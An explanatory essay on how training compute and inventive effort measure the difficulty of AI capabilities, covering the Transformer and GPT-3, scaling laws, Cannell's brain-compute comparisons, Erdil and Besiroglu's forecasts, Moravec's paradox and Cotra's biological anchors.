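# Training compute and inventive effort as measures of how hard AI capabilities are

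## What does it mean for an AI capability to be hard?

An AI capability is something that an AI system can do, such as translating a sentence or playing Go. Researchers who study AI progress call a capability hard in two senses. It is hard to train if a system needs an enormous amount of computation to acquire it, and hard to invent if researchers need long thought and many failed attempts to work out how to train such a system. A capability is often much harder in one sense than in the other, and a forecast that confuses the two can be badly wrong.

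One example is the Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, which eight researchers working at Google introduced in 2017. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a catalogue of 36 algorithmic innovations, Barnett (2025) added up the computation for every model in the Transformer paper, including the variants trained only to see which parts of the design mattered. The total was about 4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, on one machine with eight graphics chips. Three years later, OpenAI trained GPT-3, a very large Transformer, in a single run that took about 3 × 10^23 operations, some 8,000 times as many. At its full rated speed, the 2017 machine would have needed about 117 years to do the arithmetic for GPT-3.

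Barnett's total understates the compute used to develop the Transformer, because it leaves out experiments that the researchers ran but did not report and all the earlier work they drew on. But these omissions would have to raise the total by nearly four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to close the gap with GPT-3, which seems unlikely for a team with one eight-chip machine.

### Training compute

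These figures are in FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers performed by a computer, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a unit of speed, and the eight chips of 2017 could together perform about 85 trillion FLOP each second. In AI, "compute" means an amount of computation, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it.

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate. Let N be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and let D be the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes during training. For each token the computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction. It multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two FLOP per parameter. It then runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change to make the prediction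 better. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, so it adds four FLOP, and the total is six per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived this estimate, which multiplies 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, applied it to that model. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion is 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula ignores some of the work in the Transformer's attention operation, which Brown and colleagues put at typically under 10% of the total for the models they compared. It also assumes that every parameter acts on every token, so they halved the result for models where only half of the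 parameters do.

It is harder to decide which computation to include in the total. Developers first give a language model general training, called pretraining, in which it learns to predict a large body of text. Later stages, called post-training, shape its behaviour and reasoning. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only the large pretraining run, partly so that nobody has to measure again after each later adjustment. Pretraining made up 90–99% of the total when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to a joint article by writers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, so the shortcut was reasonable then. It works less well now that developers use a lot of computation to train models to reason.

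Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, creates a different problem. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, a language model called BERT, on about 3% of the training compute, according to an Epoch AI newsletter post on AI software progress. The 3% is correct for DistilBERT alone, but training it that way required BERT to be trained first.

### The cost of finding a method

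It helps to consider one component at a time, meaning a distinguishable ability, such as vision or long-horizon planning, that a developer could train or invent separately from others. A component's training compute is the FLOP used in the final training run, using a method that already exists. Its experiment compute is the FLOP used in the many smaller runs that researchers usually do beforehand to find out which methods work. Inventive effort is the research work itself, which can be measured in hours, researchers or money.

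Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides AI development into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the Transformer, unusually describes both kinds of work in a footnote. It credits one author with testing "countless model variants" and two others with spending "countless long days" building software. It doesn't give the number of hours, and papers in the field seldom do.

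Most published measures therefore count the resources used for training but not those used for invention. Company accounts do little to fill this gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), at least an estimated $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, but the company does not disclose how it divides compute between training and research. Hours of human work are also becoming a poorer measure of effort, since AI systems now do part of the research. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters, 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own measure.

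Where figures for research effort exist, economists can relate them to results by calculating the returns to research. This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a method needs, defined more exactly below) divided by the growth rate of research effort. The returns are 1 if efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles, and 2 if it quadruples.

### Comparing methods

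Judging how good a method is requires knowing what performance a given amount of compute can achieve. For language models, the usual measure is loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to training compute, model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues found that when the developer balances model size and data well, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Although these reductions look modest, Brown and colleagues noted that loss tracks performance on many practical tasks well.

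Scaling laws are patterns observed in data, and nobody has derived them from first principles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives a version with a floor below which loss cannot fall, and warns that different experiments give different slopes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn skills such as writing code.

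If we know how performance improves with training compute, we can fix a level of performance and compare how much compute each method needs to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) argues for this approach because raw scores are hard to compare. For instance, going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much harder than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. A method's algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute it needs to reach the fixed level.

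Suppose an old method needs 30 units of compute to reach some level of performance and a new method needs 10. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled, and the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) defines this gain as C′/C, here 30/10, where C is the compute of a model with the improvement and C′ is the compute a model without it would need to perform equally well. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain, so a run of 20 units with the new method counts as 60 units of the old. A developer who makes the run ten times larger and also adopts the new method has thirty times the effective compute.

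How much compute an improvement is worth depends on the test, and may also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, an early method of post-training on human examples and preferences, was worth more than 3,900 times the compute for following instructions, more than 130 times on some other language tasks, and nothing on many more. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain grows with training compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that is worth a factor of 1.1 in runs of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 in runs of 10^25. A researcher who tried it only on small models might well discard it.

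### Four combinations

With training cost on one axis and difficulty of invention on the other, capabilities and methods fall into four groups.

| | Easy to invent | Hard to invent |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to train** | Chain-of-thought prompting | The Transformer, for translation |
| **Costly to train** | GPT-3 | AlphaGo |

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to work through a problem step by step. Davidson and colleagues put its gain above 9 on many tests. It requires no extra training, but each answer costs about ten times as much to produce. Small models benefit much less, so getting the full gain without training requires already having a large model.

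The Transformer took little compute to train for its original purpose, machine translation. The larger version took three and a half days and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and on English-to-French it outscored combinations of older systems that had used about fifty times as much compute. Coming up with the design was much harder. Researchers already had attention, its central mechanism, but nearly all of them added it to recurrent networks, which process a sentence one position at a time. Vaswani and colleagues showed that they could drop the recurrent part.

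GPT-3, by contrast, took a lot of training compute but was easy to conceive. Brown and colleagues describe their approach as "relatively straightforward scaling up" of an earlier model, with more parameters, more data and longer training. But running a model of that size across many chips took a good deal of engineering, so calling GPT-3 "easy" leaves out some of the work.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was hard in both senses, requiring new ideas and a lot of training compute. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an earlier DeepMind method for learning video games, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute or more to reach AlphaGo's level, though nobody has tested this. Even with better ideas, training took a lot of compute. They count AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, among the systems whose training runs were near the largest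 of the period.

The example of Go also shows why no capability has a permanent place in the table. The compute needed to train a capability depends on the method, and a new idea can lower it. Hernandez and Brown point out that if you go back far enough, the only available method is brute-force search, which would need an astronomical amount of compute for almost anything interesting. A capability that seems to need too much compute may become practical with a new idea. Equally, a developer with enough compute can sometimes do without the idea.

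### Which difficulty is binding

A constraint is binding if relaxing it would bring the capability sooner. When compute is the binding constraint, a forecaster can extrapolate from growth in compute. Suppose that known methods would produce some capability if a developer had 1,000 times today's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.2-fold a year, through faster chips, more chips and longer runs. At that rate, developers would reach the required compute in a little under five years. If better methods also cut the requirement to a third each year, which is within the range of published estimates, it would take under three. The forecaster can also check the inputs along the way. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, for example, finds that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing about threefold a year. An Epoch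 AI model for forecasting transformative AI similarly compares an estimate of the compute required with projections of investment, hardware and algorithmic progress.

When progress depends on a new idea, this calculation can overestimate or underestimate the compute needed. A forecaster in 2016 who extrapolated from the recurrent translation systems of the day would have expected scores as high as the Transformer's to require over 10^21 FLOP, but a year later the model reached them after days of training on eight chips. The calculation can also predict that a capability will arrive once a certain amount of compute is available, when existing methods could not produce it with any affordable amount.

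The two constraints are also linked, because testing ideas takes compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute also holds back algorithmic progress. The strength of this link is uncertain, and recent experience at Anthropic suggests that better methods can produce substantial progress without ever-larger training runs. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken under 10^26 FLOP to train. He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and said that training compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders had expected.

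## Does training compute show which abilities are harder?

If harder abilities need more computation to acquire, ranking them by training compute should rank them by difficulty. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, used this idea in 2022 to place animals and machines on one scale. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI before co-founding the start-up Mechanize, used it in 2025 to estimate how far AI still has to go. Training compute separates systems that are many orders of magnitude apart, but it is much less reliable over the three or four orders that developers might still add, which is the range that matters for forecasting.

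### Brains and neural networks on one scale

Cannell's model has a single variable, which he calls cumulative optimization power:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations a network performs at each step, and T is the number of steps it trains for, so for an artificial network P is its training compute. Cannell proposes that P largely determines the relative capabilities of the best systems, provided that they use flexible designs and good learning algorithms and can store about as much information as they train on. His main claim is that ranking animals and AI systems by P would match an expert panel's ranking of their intelligence better than any other equally simple rule would, though with plenty of noise.

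To get P for a brain, Cannell treats each firing of a synapse, a connection between two nerve cells, as one operation. C is then the number of synapses, and T is the number of times they could fire before the animal matures, at about 100 times a second. A honey bee has about 10^9 synapses and matures in about 10^6 seconds, so its P is 10^9 × 100 × 10^6, or 10^17. For a human aged 30 he arrives at about 10^25. These are some of his estimates:

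| System | P (operations) | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm brain | 10^11 | Simple behaviour |
| DQN | 4 × 10^15 | Atari games |
| Honey bee brain | 10^17 | Flight, foraging |
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10^17 | Classifying images |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 | Go |
| CLIP | 10^21 | Many visual tasks |
| Owl monkey visual cortex | 10^21 | Primate vision |
| Cat brain | 2 × 10^21 | Hunting, play |
| Raven brain | 2 × 10^22 | Tool use, planning |
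| VPT | 5 × 10^22 | Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Many language tasks |
| Human language cortex | 10^24 | Language |
| Human brain | 10^25 | General intelligence |

Ranking a whole animal against a program that does one thing requires a lot of judgement. VPT is an OpenAI system that learned Minecraft mostly by imitating videos of people playing. Cannell at first wrote that it played as well as trained humans. After an organiser of a Minecraft competition for AI systems objected, he narrowed the claim to crafting diamond tools. He still ranked VPT somewhere between a cat and a raven, while the organiser put it well below a cat. Using the model to settle this dispute would be circular, because it is supposed to predict the experts' ranking.

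Cannell's firmest comparisons match one region of a brain with a network that does a similar job. Take vision. An owl monkey's brain has about 1% of the capacity of a human one, matures about ten times faster, and devotes roughly a tenth of itself to the visual cortex. Dividing the human 10^25 by 100, by 10 and by 10 again gives 10^21 for the monkey's visual cortex. CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to connect images with text, went through 400 million images 32 times and used about 10^11 operations on each:

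4 × 10^8 × 32 × 10^11 ≈ 1.3 × 10^21

The two figures are nearly equal, and Cannell judges that CLIP sees better than an owl monkey and worse than a human. But if a tenth of the human brain also handles vision, the figure for the human visual cortex is 10^24, so "between monkey and human" spans a factor of a thousand. CLIP also does only part of what a visual cortex does. Cannell estimates that classifying images, the task researchers most often use to test vision networks, occupies about 10% of the brain's vision neurons.

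Language gives a better match. Cannell assigns about a tenth of the brain to language, for an estimate of 10^24, and GPT-3's training compute is within a factor of about three of that. He also cites brain-imaging studies in which language models predicted the activity of human language areas. In some tests, the predictions were as accurate as the noise in the recordings allowed.

Brain areas and AI models are roughly similar in size for language, but not for hearing. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and at 1,000 synapses each that makes 16 trillion connections, which are loosely comparable to a network's parameters. The language areas account for perhaps 400 to 700 billion of these connections, about the size of the largest language models of 2022. The auditory cortex has around a trillion, yet OpenAI's Whisper transcribes speech nearly as well as people do with about 1.55 billion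 parameters. Machines may need far less capacity than brains for this ability, or transcription may be a small part of hearing.

A large P also doesn't guarantee that a system will learn anything. The last entry in Cannell's table is the network of computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum from 2018 to 2022, which performed about 5 × 10^28 operations and learned nothing. P limits what a system can learn, but whether the system gets near that limit depends on its design, data and goal.

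Cannell extrapolated the growth of training compute, allowing for an expected slowdown in chip progress. He estimated that AI systems reached the level of the honey bee between 2012 and 2016 and the raven between 2016 and 2024, and would reach the human level between 2026 and 2032. He gave about a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, by 2032. He did not expect scaling up an existing network to be enough, and he allowed that new algorithms might be necessary. But he thought a shortage of algorithms rarely holds the field back, because developing a new one mainly requires compute to test it.

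By 2025 the largest training runs had passed his figure for the human brain. This weakens the argument from compute alone but does not refute him, since his window has only just opened and he expected many models above the threshold to fall short of AGI. In a 2025 conversation with Matthew Barnett (then at Epoch AI, not the Barnett who catalogued algorithmic innovations), Erdil pointed out that until about 2022 one could explain the failings of AI models by their having less compute than a brain. Now that they have as much, the explanation must be that their algorithms are worse, and Erdil sees no good way to say how fast the algorithms are catching up.

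There is still a case for comparisons with the brain. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that forecasters who extrapolate from what AI can do now have a poor record. In 2013, for example, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne expected computerisation to depend on programmers planning explicitly for every contingency, but machine learning soon proved this wrong. The brain at least shows that an ability is possible with a certain amount of computation.

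### One new ability for every thousandfold increase

Erdil and Besiroglu compared the growth in training compute with the abilities AI has gained. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu said that the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, and that the field had gained perhaps three large abilities over roughly that time. The first was mastery of complex games such as Go and Dota, between 2015 and 2020. The second was sophisticated language, and the third was abstract reasoning, along with coding and mathematics. That is about one new ability every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude of compute.

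Besiroglu then listed three abilities that a system would still need before it could do any remote job: coherence over very long tasks, agency (acting on its own in pursuit of a goal), and an understanding of images, sound and video as full as a human's. He and Erdil considered limits on energy and chip production and estimated that compute could grow by another three or four orders of magnitude before AI infrastructure took up a sizeable share of world output. At three orders of magnitude per ability, that is enough for only one of the three. Largely for this reason, they expected full automation of remote work to take decades, while many in the industry expected it within a few years.

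The argument depends on the number three, which changes with small differences in how one counts abilities and compute. The count of compute starts with AlexNet in 2012, but the count of abilities starts with games in 2015, so it leaves out image recognition, the ability AlexNet made famous. Adding it gives four abilities. The choice of period also matters, because Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the most compute-intensive training runs grows about fivefold a year, which makes nine orders of magnitude over thirteen years but only seven over ten. Games also don't have to count as one ability. Listing image recognition, Atari, Go, Dota, speech recognition, image generation, language, coding and mathematics separately gives nine abilities, or one for each order of magnitude. The remaining compute would then be enough for all three missing abilities.

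Besiroglu's list groups abilities by what looks like a big step in hindsight, which is reasonable in conversation but gives no rule that another person could apply to get the same total. In their own conversation, Erdil and Barnett drew different conclusions from nearly the same count. Barnett reasoned that AI had gained game playing, language and reasoning within about ten years, so if three or four domains remain, it could gain them all in ten to fifteen. Erdil answered that compute had grown by about nine orders of magnitude in those ten years, and that nobody can repeat that growth. Barnett agreed that it was far more than developers could expect to add.

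They also disagreed about how long the list is. Barnett suggested that models might gain agency next, and that agency alone might be worth a great deal. Erdil expected models to gain something as important as mathematics before 2030, but guessed that it would be long context or the handling of images and video rather than agency. He also thought that the list grows as people learn more. Some researchers once held that certain problems were "AI-complete", so that solving one would solve everything. Others proposed common-sense questions about stacking and moving objects, and models came to answer many of these without transforming the economy. Erdil said that someone in 2010 could also have believed that only one or two things were left. If he is right, the ratio of abilities to compute is of little use for estimating how much is left to do, because nobody knows how many abilities there are.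 That undermines his and Besiroglu's estimate as well as the more optimistic ones.

### Why abilities arrive in the order they do

Compute at the frontier grew almost every year, so later abilities usually arrived when more compute was available. Sorting abilities by date will therefore give roughly the same order as sorting them by compute, whether or not the later ones needed more. For example, the Transformer set translation records in 2017 with about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, a small fraction of the compute Cannell lists for AlphaGo, which had already beaten professional Go players.

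Whitfill and colleagues start from the fact that compute and the length of task that AI agents can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Two steady trends cannot show by themselves how much one depends on the other, so they had to assume a link, and more data of the same kind would not help. A cleaner approach is to measure difficulty separately and then see how compute relates to it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does the first part by combining many tests into one numerical scale for both the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test, without assuming anything about how ability grows with time or compute. It still gives each model a single number, and models with similar numbers can be good at different things. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra had the top score in September 2026 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines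 many benchmarks, and led on mathematics but not on software engineering.

The availability of data probably explains much of the order. A game simulator produces as much practice as a learner can use, and the internet supplied trillions of words of text. But few people leave a detailed record of how they did a three-month project. Erdil told Patel that many human skills lack good training data. An ability delayed by missing data appears to need a lot of compute, even if it would take little once somebody had collected the data.

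Money and interest also affect when an ability arrives. Cannell conceded that hardly anyone funds a serious attempt to reproduce a cat's brain, and expected a direct model of even a honey bee's brain to come after AGI for the same reason. He blamed the slowness of robotics partly on hardware, since a robot has to carry chips that fit its size, cooling and power supply. So an ability may be missing because it is hard, because nobody has the data, or because nobody has paid for a serious attempt, and the date it arrives doesn't show which.

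### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or checkers fairly easily, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the example that people struggle to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at locating the cats until the 2010s.

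The multiplication takes about a hundred single-digit products and some additions. Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second. It has enough computing capacity for the multiplication but lacks a good algorithm for arithmetic.

Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Perception and movement draw on a billion years of refinement, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so brains are much better at the older abilities. Erdil thinks age alone is not enough, since basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people. He adds that doing the task better must also have brought a large reproductive advantage. An animal that communicates well gains little if the others around it communicate badly.

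Erdil uses this to guess which abilities evolution has optimised heavily, since people should differ little in those. One mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another, but nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's. In his conversation with Barnett, Erdil said that computers needed about five orders of magnitude of combined progress in hardware and software to get from the level of a middling chess club player, rated 1200, to that of a world champion, rated 2800. Human brains differ very little in size or energy use, so a gap that wide suggests that evolution never optimised brains for chess. People tend to call a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of everyone else, so they rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than muscle control, when the real order is the reverse.

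In December 2024 Erdil used this to predict that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novels and digital art, and parts of senior management before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he said he had still never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept even slightly interesting to a mathematician. His forecast for mathematics came true within two years of when he made it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describing models that began producing groundbreaking results on open problems, one after another.

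The paradox is a problem for any single scale of difficulty. Cannell's scale assumes that one brain operation is always equivalent to the same number of machine operations. If evolution refined some abilities and barely changed others, that number differs between abilities. A machine would then need more compute than the brain to learn to handle tools, and far less to learn algebra. Cannell accepts that narrow systems will match particular brain regions before any system matches the whole brain, but he attributes this to size, and his scale doesn't account for how good the brain's algorithm is.

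Training compute does not measure the difficulty of abilities that people programmed by hand. A pocket calculator has a training compute of zero because an engineer built in its method. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, relied mainly on searching through enormous numbers of positions. Measured by training compute, arithmetic and chess would look like almost the easiest abilities, but only because people had already worked out the methods.

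The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would rate a sample of tasks by how hard they are for people and for machines, then plot the results. He says researchers instead remember the tasks that interest them and ignore thousands that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and others that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. The remaining tasks are hard for one and easy for the other, so the two kinds of difficulty appear to be opposites. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the milder claim that difficulty for people and difficulty for computers are "just not particularly aligned".

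Narayanan's best counterexample is vision. People used to cite it as proof of the paradox, until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012, using ideas that researchers had largely worked out in the 1980s. By Cannell's figures, AlexNet needed a thousandth of the compute of AlphaGo, so an ancient skill took much less compute than a recent one. But AlexNet was well below human level, and even the networks that beat people on its benchmark a few years later made simple mistakes. CLIP, which recognizes unfamiliar images much better, took about twice as much compute as AlphaGo. Whether vision takes less compute than Go therefore depends on how much of vision is included, which is again the problem of counting abilities.

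He also doubts that reasoning is a single skill that is easy for machines. He thinks closed domains with quick, accurate feedback are much easier than open ones. A chess program can get the result of a game immediately, but nobody can grade a million legal arguments. This difference in feedback explains the progress in mathematics at least as well as evolution does, because a computer can check a proof. Besides compute, forecasters can therefore look at whether a computer can tell good work from bad.

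### The abilities of 2025 and 2026

AI progress sped up from 2024. If each large ability requires about three orders of magnitude more training compute, progress should instead slow when compute stops growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. That September, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which were trained to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the top score then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training.

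AI models have improved since GPT-4 without a matching increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the strongest models used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant more than fifty times. GPT-5 probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, but was better at coding and search. According to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pretraining would have taken 10^27 FLOP if it had followed the pattern of earlier versions, each about a hundred times larger than the last.

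The gain came from post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. By Epoch AI's rough figures, the new reasoning techniques let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training.

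Pretraining losses show that the base models had barely changed. According to Anthropic figures reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3.

In 2025, Patel put it to Besiroglu that reasoning had taken about 1% additional compute. Besiroglu replied that this looks small only to people who already have everything that reasoning builds on. A team that set out to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of chips and tens of trillions of tokens of text to give the model the knowledge it reasons with. The team would also have had to make the model fast enough to practise on many problems and to be useful. On this view, the compute needed for reasoning includes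 the pretraining, and agency may look just as simple in a few years after an equally long preparation. This is a good reply, but it means that the compute an ability takes on top of an existing model differs from the compute a developer would need to start from nothing. The count of three orders of magnitude per ability mixes the two.

Defenders can also say that the pause was temporary. Post-training started from such a small base that developers could multiply it many times with little effect on total compute. One estimate is that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap in eight months. After that, further increases in post-training would raise the total substantially. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. It also estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments as well as final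 runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so by that measure compute never stopped growing. But this last defence replaces training compute with experiment compute, which is closer to a measure of inventive effort.

Events in 2026 partly support the defenders, since large new abilities arrived when pretraining improved again. The figures OpenAI published in November show little change in pretraining loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then a steep fall from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Pachocki links the breakthroughs in mathematics to this fall, saying that they began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Mowshowitz is cautious about the causal claim because everything about the models was improving at the same time, and he notes that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may distort the older figures. Loss also falls with better methods, not just with more compute.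 Anthropic reached the frontier in 2026 with most of its models under 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs of 2025 were nine orders of magnitude above AlexNet, they used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so these Anthropic models gained abilities with less compute than those runs.

Erdil and Besiroglu could reply that research mathematics is part of the reasoning ability they had already counted, and that the abilities they considered missing are still missing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* supports the second point. It reports that in November 2026 Epoch staff gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from their own jobs, and none met the standard the staff expect of an employee. But a theory is hard to prove wrong if it can treat any new achievement as part of an ability already counted. Erdil and Besiroglu did name in advance some results that would change their minds. For Besiroglu,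 one was a system that could finish an arbitrary new video game with no tutorials online.

Loss may be a better measure than compute, because it reflects better methods as well as larger runs, though it misses what post-training adds. If the recent trend continues, OpenAI's models should gain further transformative abilities as their loss falls towards 0.7, but nobody can say which, and loss is no more help than compute in predicting them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, said of OpenAI's graph that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on its scale.

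## Is it cheaper to learn an ability or to design the learner?

Cannell's figures for brains cover only the operations a brain performs after birth, not the evolution that produced it. In humans, learning and the design of the learner are easy to tell apart. A person learns to speak, read and reason over a few decades, using a brain whose design took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. The learning corresponds roughly to training compute. Evolution corresponds to experiment compute, since each generation varied slightly in design and the more successful variants left more offspring.

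*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated both. Ajeya Cotra was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. She wanted to know how much computation it would take, using the methods of 2020, to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She used the two biological figures as reference points, or anchors, and adjusted them for differences between brains and machines.

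### A lifetime of learning

The lifetime estimate is a single multiplication. Cotra assumes that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP each second, and that an intelligent person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to their most productive:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

That is about three times the training compute of GPT-3. The uncertainty is mostly in the brain's speed rather than the number of seconds. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, put the speed between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, which would make a lifetime of computation 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Cannell's figure of 10^25 is within that range.

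Cotra thought a machine would need more than 10^24 FLOP, and her median estimate was a thousand times higher. One reason is that AI models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. She also expected a machine to need about ten times the brain's computation to do the same thinking. A bigger model needs more training data too, so that factor of ten counts twice. Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, had found that human technology tends to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as its natural counterparts. Babies may also be born with useful assumptions about faces, language and physical objects, which a machine would have to get some other way.

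For this last reason, the lifetime figure does not measure the compute needed to learn from nothing. *Biological Anchors*, a review of Cotra's report by the blogger Scott Alexander, counts everything a person's ancestors went through during evolution as part of that person's training data, along with what the person saw as a child.

Cotra gave the lifetime estimate only a 5% chance of being about right. AlphaStar had taken roughly 10^23 FLOP and about $1 million. If a few orders of magnitude more were enough for transformative AI, some company could have bought it for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had. That was a fair argument in 2020, and companies have since tested the estimate with much larger runs. If the largest runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, each used about 500 times Cotra's estimate of the compute in a human lifetime, and none produced transformative AI. If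 methods also improved threefold a year, those runs were equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is more than her adjusted median, which rose to about 10^28 FLOP after she ruled out amounts that companies had tried.

### The cost of evolution

For evolution, Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation that animals were doing at any given moment. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the computation she uses nematodes, tiny worms with a few thousand connections between their nerve cells. About 10^21 of them are alive at any time, and she gives each 10^4 FLOP/s:

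10^16 s × 10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

The worms' total of 10^25 FLOP/s is slightly more than that of 7 billion humans, who at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, and for most of history there were hardly any humans. The number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same over that time, so Cotra concludes that our average ancestor was tiny as well.

Cotra says she spent less time on this estimate than on any other, and it could be wrong in either direction. It may be too low because it leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and because the chemistry of DNA in the simplest animals might take more compute to simulate than their nervous systems do. It may be too high because engineers could use far smaller populations and cleaner tests of ability than evolution did. She left the figure unadjusted, partly to let these errors offset each other,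 and called this a fudge.

### What the gap means

By these estimates, evolving the design of the human brain took 10^17 times as much computation as one person's learning. The design had to evolve only once for everybody, but raising all 7 billion people to the age of 32 would still take 7 × 10^33 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the evolution estimate.

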